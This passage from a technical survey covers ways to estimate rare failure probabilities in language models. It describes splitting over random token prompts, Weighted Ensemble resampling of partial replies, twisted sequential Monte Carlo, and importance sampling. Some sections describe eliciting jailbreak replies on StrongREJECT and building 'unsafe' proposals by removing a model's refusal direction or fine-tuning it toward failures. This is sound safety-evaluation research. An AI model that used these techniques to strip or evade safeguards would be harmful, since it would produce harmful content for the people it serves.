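The other way to deal with discrete tokens is to move a vector of real numbers and turn it into a prompt before each run. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) does this with a method called RARETRAP, which needs only the model's replies, not its activations or gradients.

A second language model, the surrogate, provides the tokens and their embeddings. Let μ and C be the mean and covariance of these embeddings. RARETRAP turns a random vector into a prompt and a score as follows:

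1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, compute the point μ + C^(1/2)QR_ℓz. R_ℓ is a random rotation for position ℓ, and Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space. The program draws both once and then keeps them fixed.
3. Replace each point with the surrogate token whose embedding is nearest, and join the 40 tokens into text.
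4. Send the text to the model under test and score the reply.

These steps define the input distribution, so the failure probability has a definite value that researchers can check by plain sampling. Anyone can also rerun the failing prompts.

The numbers in z can change by small amounts, but the score still changes in jumps. This is because every z in a small region gives the same 40 tokens, and therefore the same reply and score. The continuous version adds a step size that controls roughly how many tokens each move replaces.

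Eshra and colleagues studied two faults that waste computing resources. The first is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, scored by its length. The second is repetition, scored as 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where D_n is the share of runs of n consecutive tokens in the reply that are distinct. If a fifth of the runs of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, just above their failure threshold of 0.99.

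Before splitting, RARETRAP tries 200 random prompts, and if at least 20 of them fail, it reports that share and stops. Otherwise, it applies standard subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level, a survival fraction of 0.1 and the component-wise kernel, which moves each number in z by a uniform random amount of up to w in either direction. It adjusts w between levels to keep the acceptance rate near 30%.

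#### Results

The table gives the estimates for eight openly available models, with each model's own embeddings and with those of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the surrogate.

| Model | Long reply, own | Long reply, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition, own | Repetition, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.445 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.225 |
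| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 | 0.485 | 0.064 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 | 0.575 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0039 | 0.016 | 0.0073 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.00041 | 0.0061 |

Most of these failures are not rare. Only two of the 40 runs on open models, which include two newer models, gave estimates below 10⁻³. Sixteen of the runs stopped after the first 200 prompts without any splitting.

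The prompts are random strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities do not estimate how often the faults occur in real use. Changing the surrogate can change the estimate for the same model by a factor of more than 50, and they suggest fixing one surrogate to compare models. They tested the two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, with the same two surrogates. Qwen3.8-27B was 55 times as likely as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to give a long reply with one surrogate and 13 times as likely with the other, so the size of a difference between models also depends on the surrogate.

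Two commercial models were harder to make fail. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ probability of reaching 6,000 tokens at medium reasoning effort, and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ of reaching 20,000 tokens at high effort. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3 × 10⁻². Neither model used greedy decoding, so the estimates reflect randomness in both the prompts and the replies. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude, a share that fell to about 30% by the fourth level.

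Splitting helps most for Claude. At medium effort, plain sampling with the same 3,700 queries would produce 0.9 failures on average, with a 42% chance of producing none. Splitting with perfect draws would have an error of about 17%. For GPT-5.4, plain sampling with the same 1,900 queries would produce 25 failures on average and have an error of 20%, so splitting offered little gain.

#### Checks on the estimates

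Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases, with five runs each. In all four, the average RARETRAP estimate fell inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in this comparison.

They also raised the length threshold for four models. Any reply that reaches 100,000 tokens also reaches 20,000, so for a fixed prompt distribution the probability cannot rise with the threshold. But the estimate rose from 0.0093 at 20,000 tokens to 0.015 at 100,000 for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and from 0.0039 at 20,000 to 0.0076 at 32,768 for Qwen3-14B. With perfect draws, each estimate would have an error of about 10–15%, so either the real errors are larger or the runs used different random rotations and therefore different prompt distributions.

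Tied scores are another source of error. They occur when different vectors produce the same prompt, or when different prompts produce replies of the same length. The program multiplies the estimate by 0.1 at every level without counting the survivors, so ties make the estimate too low. When Eshra and colleagues reduced z from 200 numbers to 100 for Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, the length threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row. The run needed six levels to reach failure, and they reported no probability for it.

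## Rare responses of a language model to one fixed prompt

A language model normally samples each token at random, so one prompt can produce many different replies. With the prompt fixed, all the randomness is in the reply, which a judge model usually scores once it is finished. Trajectory splitting can copy partial replies and have the model complete each copy separately, so it doesn't need a Markov chain Monte Carlo kernel.

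### Copying partial replies with weights

Suppose a model continues a children's story, and failure means that a classifier rates the finished story as toxic. The program starts eight continuations, gives each a weight of 1/8, and pauses them after 20 tokens. Seven are ordinary and one has turned menacing. The program keeps four of the ordinary continuations and replaces the other three with copies of the menacing one, so that each group has four. It then divides each group's original total weight equally among its four members.

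After another 20 tokens, the four ordinary stories are still ordinary, three of the menacing ones are still menacing, and one now contains a threat. The program divides the places again:

| Pause | Group | Total weight | Places | Weight of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 7/8 | 4 | 7/32 |
| 1 | Menacing | 1/8 | 4 | 1/32 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 28/32 | 3 | 7/24 |
| 2 | Menacing | 3/32 | 3 | 1/32 |
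| 2 | Threatening | 1/32 | 2 | 1/64 |

If one of the two threatening stories ends up toxic and no other story does, the estimate is that story's weight, 1/64. An estimate from eight plain replies could only be a multiple of 1/8.

Here the ordinary stories stay in the population at full weight, whereas multilevel splitting discards every particle below the current level. If one of them turned toxic near the end, the estimate would jump by 7/24. These jumps are rare, but they make the estimate vary a lot between runs when the groups do not separate safe beginnings from dangerous ones.

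### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced this scheme in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied it to replies. Their algorithm keeps N partial replies and works as follows:

1. Start with N empty replies, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every reply to the next checkpoint, a preset number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
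3. Sort the partial replies into bins, and add up the weight W_b in each bin b.
4. Give each occupied bin a number of places n_b, at least one, with N places in all. The experiments use roughly equal numbers.
5. Fill each place in bin b with a reply drawn at random from that bin, with probability proportional to its weight. Its new weight is W_b/n_b.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last checkpoint, and then let the model finish the replies. The estimate is the total weight of those that fail.

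The original model generates all the tokens, so there is no second model to train. The pauses also come at the same token counts for every reply, so a graphics processor can extend all N replies at once.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. Let h(x), the committor from trajectory splitting, be the probability that a partial reply x ends in failure if the model simply continues it. Let S be the sum of weight times h over all N replies. At the start every reply is empty, so h equals p for each, and S = p.

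Extending the replies leaves S unchanged on average, because the average of h over the possible next tokens equals h before the token is added. Step 5 also leaves S unchanged on average. Each place in bin b receives reply i with probability wᵢ/W_b and carries weight W_b/n_b, so its average contribution to S is the sum of wᵢhᵢ over the replies in the bin, divided by n_b. The n_b places together therefore contribute the sum of wᵢhᵢ on average, which is what the bin contributed before the step. At the end, h is 1 for a failing reply and 0 for any other, so S is the estimate.

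This argument holds for any N, even if the program chooses the bins after looking at the current replies, as long as it doesn't use later tokens to choose them.

### What the bins change

Bins affect the variance. For large N and bins fixed in advance, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is about σ²/N, where

σ² = U₀ + Σ (π²/α)(U + V).

The sum runs over all intermediate checkpoints and all bins. For each bin, π is the probability that a random partial reply falls into it, and α is the bin's share of the N places. V is the variance of h among the replies in the bin, which measures how much the bin mixes safe and dangerous beginnings. U is the average variance that the next stretch of tokens adds to h, and U₀ is this average for the first stretch. Plain sampling has variance p(1 − p)/N, so the efficiency gain is p(1 − p)/σ².

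Take a single checkpoint at which 1% of stories have turned menacing. Of those, 1% end up toxic, and ordinary stories never do, so p = 10⁻⁴. With one bin for each kind and half the places in each:

- U₀ is about 10⁻⁶.
- The menacing bin has V = 0 and U = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and it contributes (0.01²/0.5) × 0.0099, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶.
- The ordinary bin contributes nothing.

σ² is therefore about 3 × 10⁻⁶. With N = 1,000, the relative error is about 55%, compared with 316% for plain sampling, a gain of 34. If the program instead sorted the stories into two bins at random, σ² would be 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, slightly worse than plain sampling, and every further checkpoint with useless bins would add to it.

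The formula is minimised when each bin's share of the places is proportional to π√(U + V). In the example, this would give almost all the places to the menacing bin and raise the gain to 50. U and V are unknown in real cases, so equal shares are a cautious default.

The ideal bins would group replies by h, which is as hard to compute here as the ideal score is in other forms of splitting. At the early checkpoints, Liu and colleagues instead use the language model's hidden states, because earlier research found that these can predict whether a reply will be safe before the text shows it. The judge's score for the unfinished text would be less useful at this stage, because it measures how harmful the text already is, and nearly every story looks harmless after ten tokens.

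The program represents each partial reply by a vector of hidden states, such as the average over its tokens at one layer. It groups similar vectors with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of several cluster centres. The clustering doesn't use information about which clusters are dangerous, but it helps because giving each cluster an equal share of the copies produces extra copies of any unusual kind of beginning, including the dangerous ones. At a preset checkpoint, the program switches to bins based on the judge's score.

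These clusters depend on the replies in the current run, but the variance formula assumes fixed bins, so it is only approximate here. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and use the formula as a diagnostic. The proof that the estimate is unbiased still applies.

### Results on stories

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, with a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. Each run used 14,336 replies. The reference probability of a toxic reply, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, came from sampling 1,048,576 replies directly from the model. About 13 were toxic, so the estimate has a relative standard error of about 28%.

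The table compares Weighted Ensemble with two methods that learn to steer the model towards failures. One is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, explained below. The other is LMTailRisk, the importance sampler that Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built from deliberately unsafe versions of the model. Each relative error is the reported standard deviation between runs divided by the reference. The figures for plain sampling and the gains of the two steering methods are calculated from the plain-sampling formula.

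| Method | Average estimate | Relative error of one run | Runs that returned zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | | 237% | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 348% | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 300% | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 565% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 386% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
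| Weighted Ensemble, last token's state at layer 3, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 236% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, last token's states at layer 3 and final layer, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 167% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted Ensemble, average state at layer 4, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 161% | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The best setting would therefore need about 3.7 million replies for a 10% error, compared with 8.1 million for plain sampling. Liu and colleagues tried many layers and switching points, so the best result is probably partly due to chance. The comparison also leaves out the judge's extra work at the checkpoints.

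The paper also reports a "relative error" of 4.2% for the best setting and 1.0% for the second best. This is the gap between the average of all the runs and the reference, so it does not show how far off a single run is likely to be. With 40 runs, the average for the best setting is uncertain by about 25% of the reference, so a gap of a few percent is luck, and so is the difference between 1.0% and 4.2%. Even the averages of the poor settings are within the range that chance allows, as expected from an unbiased method.

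Liu and colleagues report running 40 seeds, but the shares of Weighted Ensemble runs that gave an estimate of zero are all multiples of 1/34. Those rows may therefore include only 34 runs, which would make the averages slightly less certain.

Weighted Ensemble's clearest advantage is that it rarely estimates the probability as zero. A run also produces many toxic replies for the tester to read (77% of the final replies in the best setting), although some begin with the same long stretch of text.

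### Results on jailbreaks

For larger models, Liu and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own automatic judge. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B from five runs of 1,024 replies each. The errors are again standard deviations divided by the reference, which here comes from 10,000 plain replies.

| Request | Reference | Weighted Ensemble estimate | Its relative error | Relative error of plain sampling | Share of final replies that were jailbreaks |
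|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 20% | 19% | 2.9% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 20% | 16% | 2.3% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 27% | 62% | 0.6% |

None of these events is very rare. Weighted Ensemble hardly raised the share of jailbreaks, and for the hate request its final replies contained fewer jailbreaks than plain sampling would give. Its errors on the first two requests are about the same as plain sampling's.

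Weighted Ensemble appears to do better on the illegal goods request. But 0.6% of 1,024 replies is about six jailbreaks per run, which would normally give an error of 40% or more, and a spread measured from five runs is uncertain by about a third. Weighted Ensemble beat both steering methods on all three requests, mostly because the steering methods did worse than plain sampling would have.

### Changing the definition of failure

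Weighted Ensemble can reuse its replies if the tester later broadens the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues ran each method once on another story prompt with a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 without generating new replies. The reference probability rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. For most Weighted Ensemble settings, the estimates were within about 2% of the new reference on average, while those from the two steering methods were about 60% too low. A model steered towards the most toxic stories seldom writes the milder ones that the new threshold includes.

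Only someone with access to the model's weights can read the hidden states. Liu and colleagues note that users of a closed model could instead use the judge's score or the representations of a separate text model. The service would also have to let them continue a partial reply. On the story prompt, bins based only on the score did worse than plain sampling, so this version needs testing before anyone relies on it.

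### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo methods, which include splitting, extend a population of samples step by step, weight them and resample in proportion to the weights. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) explains that when only finished replies have scores, the standard version has no information for weighting unfinished ones. A *twist function* ψ provides that information by estimating how likely each partial reply is to end in the target event. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues proposed learning such functions for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024).

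*Foresight* (2026) sets out the resulting estimator for rare events in other random processes. Applied to replies, with ψ = 1 for the empty reply and a running estimate of 1, it repeats these steps:

1. Extend each partial reply to the next checkpoint.
2. Give it the weight ψ(new text)/ψ(old text). At the end of the reply, ψ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the average weight.
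4. Draw N replies with probabilities proportional to the weights.

In the story example with p = 10⁻⁴, suppose ψ is 0.01 for menacing stories and 0.0001 for ordinary ones. The average weight at the checkpoint is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. After resampling, about 50% of the stories are menacing, up from 1%, and about 0.5% of all stories end up toxic. Each toxic story has a final weight of 1/0.01 = 100, so the final average is about 0.5, and the product of the two averages is 10⁻⁴.

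The twist can also guide the choice of tokens. The program multiplies the probability of each possible next token by ψ for the resulting text, samples from the adjusted probabilities, and corrects the weights for the change. If ψ equaled the committor, every reply would end in failure and every run would return exactly p. If ψ is inaccurate, the estimate is still unbiased as long as ψ is positive wherever failure remains possible, but its variance can be very large.

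Zhao and colleagues train ψ by *contrastive twist learning*, which keeps the language model fixed and trains a small network to adjust the model's next-token probabilities towards failures. But this training needs examples of failures. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, found that learning becomes hard when the target replies are unlikely under the original model. They therefore refine the model repeatedly on its own output, so that the target replies become more likely with each round.

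### Learning the twist in levels

*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, an earlier paper from August 2026 by four of the five Weighted Ensemble authors, proposes another remedy. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as contrastive twist learning with a classifier's score as a curriculum. The method trains the twist on samples with progressively higher scores.

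This method applies the idea of adaptive splitting to the training data. If 1 reply in 100,000 fails, a batch of 10,000 will probably contain no failures to learn from, but it always contains 1,000 replies in the top tenth by score. A twist trained on those 1,000 makes higher scores more common, and the higher-scoring replies can then serve as examples for the next stage. However, the method needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. Liu and colleagues do not include it in their main comparisons with Weighted Ensemble.

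Xun and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it needs a graded score. They argue that most unwanted behaviour is binary, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does not, and that someone would have to design a good score for each behaviour separately.

Their benchmark measures how much compute a method needs to learn to produce failing replies that resemble the model's own failures. They drew 50 million replies of at most 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts. They used simple text rules to check the replies for seven behaviours, such as profanity or switching into Chinese, and chose 21 tasks with failure probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

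With only pass-or-fail labels, contrastive twist learning did no better than fine-tuning the model on failures found by plain sampling. When the trained methods had high errors, it was usually on the tasks with the rarest failures, where they found few examples to learn from. The benchmark measures how realistic the generated failures are, so ranking the methods by the error of their probability estimates could give a different order.

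The one billion labelled replies could also serve as a reference for Weighted Ensemble. They include 108 pairs of prompt and behaviour with at least 500 failures each, so the probabilities are known to within 5%. This is much more precise than an estimate from the 13 toxic stories in Liu and colleagues' reference. Bins made from hidden states would work for these pairs even without a graded score.

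### Cutting a reply and rewriting the rest

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a finished reply and changes it, using transition path sampling, a method from computational chemistry. Each move cuts the current reply at a random token, keeps the part before the cut, and has the model write a new ending. The chain then accepts or rejects the new reply.

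The chain's target is a tilted distribution, in which each reply's probability is proportional to its probability under the model times e^(−λφ), where φ is a number computed from the reply and λ sets the strength of the bias. A negative λ favours replies with a high φ. The bias is similar to the penalty that Tit and colleagues use for image classifiers.

The acceptance rule is simple, because the old and new replies share their beginning and the model itself wrote both endings. The model's probabilities therefore cancel in the Metropolis-Hastings ratio. If every token is equally likely to be the cutting point, the chain accepts with probability

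min(1, (T_old/T_new) × e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))),

where T is the number of tokens in each reply. With λ = −0.5 and equal lengths, the chain always accepts a change that raises φ from 8 to 10, and it accepts the reverse change 37% of the time.

The same move can act as a kernel for static splitting on whole replies. Without the tilt, the chain accepts a new ending with probability min(1, T_old/T_new) if the new reply scores at or above the current level. Earlier cuts change more of the reply. But if a 50-token reply scores highly because of an odd phrase in its first ten tokens, four cuts in five leave that phrase unchanged. The rest replace nearly the whole reply, and the new one will usually score below the level. Late in a run, most particles may therefore keep the openings they were copied with.

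#### Combining the biased runs

Failures are more frequent in a biased run, so their frequency has to be converted back to the original model's. Suppose λ = −0.9, and φ is 10 for failing replies and 0 for all others. The tilt makes each failure e⁹, or about 8,100, times more likely relative to other replies. If the original model fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴, about 45% of replies in the biased run fail.

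The tester doesn't know p in advance but can estimate it by comparing this run with an unbiased one. Ordinary replies make up nearly 100% of the unbiased run and 55% of the biased one, so the tilted probabilities must have been divided by a constant Z = 1/0.55, or about 1.81. The failure probability is then 0.448 × 1.81/8,100, or about 10⁻⁴.

In a real case φ takes many values, and two runs with very different λ may have almost no replies in common. Dorman and colleagues therefore use several values of λ and combine all the samples with a method called MBAR (Multistate Bennett Acceptance Ratio). A reply with value φ receives the weight

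1 / Σ_j α_j e^(−λ_j φ)/Z_j,

where the sum runs over the biased runs, α_j is the share of all samples that came from run j, and Z_j is its constant. Each Z_j is the average of e^(−λ_j φ) under the original model, and the weighted samples can estimate this average too. The program starts with a guess for the constants and recomputes them until they stop changing. The failure probability is then the average over all samples of the weight, counting zero for replies that do not fail.

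The estimate converges to the true value as the chains get longer, but as in splitting, the chains can miss failure regions and produce correlated samples. Dorman and colleagues compute bootstrap intervals by repeating the calculation on randomly redrawn samples.

They tested the approach on a small story model with 8 million parameters, estimating how often it writes text that a readability index rates as very hard to read, and how often it writes a reply to which it assigns a very high or very low probability. Readability and probability both take little computing. When the quantity of interest takes a lot of computing, such as a judge's verdict, they suggest biasing the chain with a correlated quantity that takes less.

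All these methods estimate the failure probability for a single prompt, but a service's failure rate depends on all the prompts its users send. Dorman and colleagues suggest estimating the probability for a few test prompts and then extrapolating to the much larger number in deployment with a method that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The forecast then also depends on how well the test prompts represent the riskiest prompts in deployment.

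## Splitting, importance sampling or formal verification

Splitting needs a score and a way to move its particles or continue them from a saved state. Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution under which the network fails more often, and a formula for how likely each sample is under both the original distribution and the proposal. Its samples are independent, so the runs can happen in parallel and there is no Markov chain to check. Formal verification needs the network's weights and a stated set of inputs, and it usually gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a frequency.

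### Importance sampling with a known direction

In the linear test case, an input fails when w·x ≥ 5. A good proposal is a normal distribution with its mean shifted from zero to 5w and its variance unchanged. The score then follows a bell curve centred on 5, so half of the samples fail. A failing sample with score s gets the weight

f(x)/g(x) = e^(12.5 − 5s),

where f is the density of the input distribution and g the density of the proposal. A failure that scores 5 has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and one that scores 6 has a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The estimate is the average weight over all samples, counting zero for those that do not fail.

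The average of the squared weight, again counting zero for non-failures, is e²⁵ × P(Z ≥ 10), where Z is a standard normal variable. This comes to 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is 6.7 times p². The error is therefore

(relative error)² = (6.7 − 1)/N,

or 7.5% for 1,000 runs. Splitting with 20 moves per level would need about 1.2 million runs for the same error, and plain sampling about 610 million. The number of inputs d makes no difference, because the proposal changes the distribution only along w and the weight depends only on s.

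All of this depends on knowing w. If the tester shifts the mean by 5 in a direction 30° away from w, the error with 1,000 runs rises to about 215%. At 45°, the variance is higher than with plain sampling. One gradient gives the exact direction for a single linear unit, but in a deeper network the failure boundary can curve, and the gradient at an ordinary input may not point towards the most likely failures. An optimiser that searches for the most likely failing input can supply the shift, but only for failures that it finds.

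Importance sampling, like splitting, can miss a failure region. In the earlier example with two failure regions on a line, the network fails above 5 and, much more often, below −4. A proposal centred on 5 produces a sample below −4 about once in 10¹⁹ draws. Nearly every estimate would therefore be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low, with an apparent error of 7.5%. If the tester knows about both regions and draws half the samples around 5 and half around −4, 1,000 samples estimate the failure probability correctly, with an error of about 10%.

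### Weight degeneracy

A tester who doesn't know the direction might widen the input distribution instead, so that failures become more common on every side. Suppose the proposal raises the standard deviation of each input from 1 to 1.1. Failures in the linear test case become about ten times more common. But each input now contributes its own factor to the weight, and the average square of that factor is

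1.1/√(2 − 1/1.1²) = 1.0154.

The factors multiply, so with d inputs the average squared weight is 1.0154ᵈ. For the test case, this gives:

| Inputs | Average squared weight | Variance of the estimate, relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 784 | 160,000 | 17,000 |

The average weight is always 1, but with 784 inputs a typical sample has a weight of about 1/2,000. A very few samples therefore carry nearly all the total weight, which is called weight degeneracy. Most runs include none of those samples, so their estimates are far too low. By the effective sample size formula, about 160,000 weighted samples are equivalent to one ordinary sample.

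Webb and colleagues ruled out importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with the number of inputs. The two calculations show that this objection applies when the tester doesn't know which direction leads to failure. The proposal then has to change many inputs at once, and the weights degenerate. Splitting has no such weights, since its kernel preserves the input distribution above each level. When the tester does know the direction, importance sampling does much better than splitting, however many inputs there are.

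### Unsafe versions of a language model

Importance weights can degenerate in language models too, because the weight of a reply is a product with one factor per token, just as the weight of a simulated drive has one factor per time step. Each token's factor is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April 2026, presents the importance sampler that served as a baseline for Weighted Ensemble under the name LMTailRisk. Angell and colleagues build the proposal from the model under test:

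1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and average its activations over each set. The difference between the averages is the "refusal direction".
2. Remove a share λ of this direction from the activations at every layer while the model writes. The model then refuses less often.
3. Mix the next-token probabilities, taking a share α from the original model and the rest from the unsafe one.
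4. After the first t tokens, let the original model write the rest of the reply.

Steps 3 and 4 limit the weights, because the mixture keeps each token's factor at or below 1/α and every token after the switch has a factor of 1. With α = 0.5 and t = 10, no reply can have a weight above 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Angell and colleagues choose λ, α and t by sampling replies with random settings for a tenth of the requests. They use the weighted harmful replies to find the setting closest to the ideal proposal, then apply that setting to every request.

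They tested five models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the two figures were 1.0% and 27%. Many requests therefore have a small but positive failure probability that a single reply would almost never reveal.

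Importance sampling with 1,000 replies per request mostly agreed with plain sampling with 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies. The plain sampling reference is too small to confirm the second claim, because 10,000 replies contain one harmful reply on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴, and none 37% of the time. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies, so the reference estimates for the rarest remaining failures tend to be too high. The reference has a relative error of 10% or less only for probabilities of about 1% and above.

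Some of the estimates are far too small for plain sampling to check, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request. An estimate this low can mean that the model almost never gives a harmful reply, or that the only harmful replies the proposal produced were ones the original model would almost never write, and it missed more likely ones.

Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated probability of harm. Grok-3 wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated harm probability was zero with the original wording and 14% with the most harmful paraphrase. A single prompt's failure probability is therefore a poor guide to a deployed model's behaviour.

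Angell and colleagues instead use the whole set of estimates. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a failure probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If one request in 1,000 has one above τ, this chance is 63% for 1,000 new requests. They estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and used it to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions agreed well with the results.

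### Training the proposal

Steering a model towards unsafe replies requires examples of the target behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) instead trains a proposal by adjusting the model's weights with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weight matrices.

The method is based on a formula that separates two sources of error:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

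Here r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail, and χ² is the variance of the weights among failures divided by the square of their mean. The first term is large when failures are rare under the proposal, and the second is large when the weights among failures are very uneven. In the linear test case with the shifted mean, r is 0.5 and χ² is 2.3. The terms are then 1 and 4.7, so most of the error comes from uneven weights.

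Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate 128 replies from the current proposal.
2. Compute a surrogate for each reply, which is a differentiable quantity that rises as failure becomes more likely. If failure means that a certain token appears, the surrogate is the average logarithm of that token's probability over all positions.
3. Subtract a penalty, which is a strength λ times the distance (KL divergence) between the proposal's next-token probabilities and the original model's, added up over the reply.
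4. Change the LoRA weights to raise the result.
5. Raise λ if the effective sample size is below its target, and lower it otherwise.

After 300 steps, the program freezes the proposal and draws fresh replies for the estimate. The surrogate only guides training. A separate pass-or-fail test defines failure, so a graded score is not necessary.

#### Checking estimates near 10⁻⁹

Most of the test events were of the form "this token appears somewhere in the reply". An efficient way to get a reference value for these events is to sample ordinary replies and, for each one, add up the model's probability of writing the target token at each position until the token appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event. About a million replies were enough to measure a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with an error of 0.7%. These reference values cover smaller probabilities than the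 plain-sampling checks of earlier methods on trained networks, but the method works only for events defined by tokens.

For ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token replies from GPT-2 Small, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 replies for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. This standard is loose, since plain sampling meets it for an event of probability p with about 3/p replies, enough for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. Including training, which took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor, the method was about 950 times more efficient than plain sampling. The gains were generally smaller on Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters.

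Training a proposal is less efficient than plain sampling for common events. When the event was three given words appearing in order, the method used about 60 times as much computing time as plain sampling at a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³. The two were about equally efficient at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the trained proposal was 35 times more efficient at 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. When the words could appear in any order, the largest gain was a factor of 11, because the proposal had to cover every order.

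#### Comparison with Markov chains

The same researchers compared their method with the Markov chain approach of Dorman and colleagues, which cuts a reply at a random point and rewrites the rest. They biased the chains with the same surrogate and gave them 1.38 times the computing budget of one estimate from the trained proposal. The results for five tokens in 10-token replies were:

| Reference probability | Trained proposal | Share of its replies with the token | Markov chains |
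|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 35% | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% | 0 |

The Markov chains never produced the three rarest tokens, but the bias was weak. It made the most common token only 1.7 times as frequent, and the next most common about 6 times as frequent. The researchers used the same bias strengths for every event without tuning them, so a stronger bias might have produced more of the tokens. The comparison also doesn't test splitting, since the chains had no levels and copied no survivors.

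A closer test used twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial replies. The program scored each partial reply by sampling short continuations and computing the surrogate on them. Over ten events with probabilities from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, the method was 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, and the copies ended up sharing a few beginnings.

Splitting is at a disadvantage when a failure depends on one very unlikely step, because it never changes the probability of the next step. Suppose even the most promising beginning gives the target token a one-in-a-million chance of coming next. Splitting can fill the population with copies of that beginning, but it would still need about a million of them to see the token once. Importance sampling can raise that chance directly. Splitting is better suited to failures that build up over many steps, each fairly likely given the one before.

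#### What the surrogate can miss

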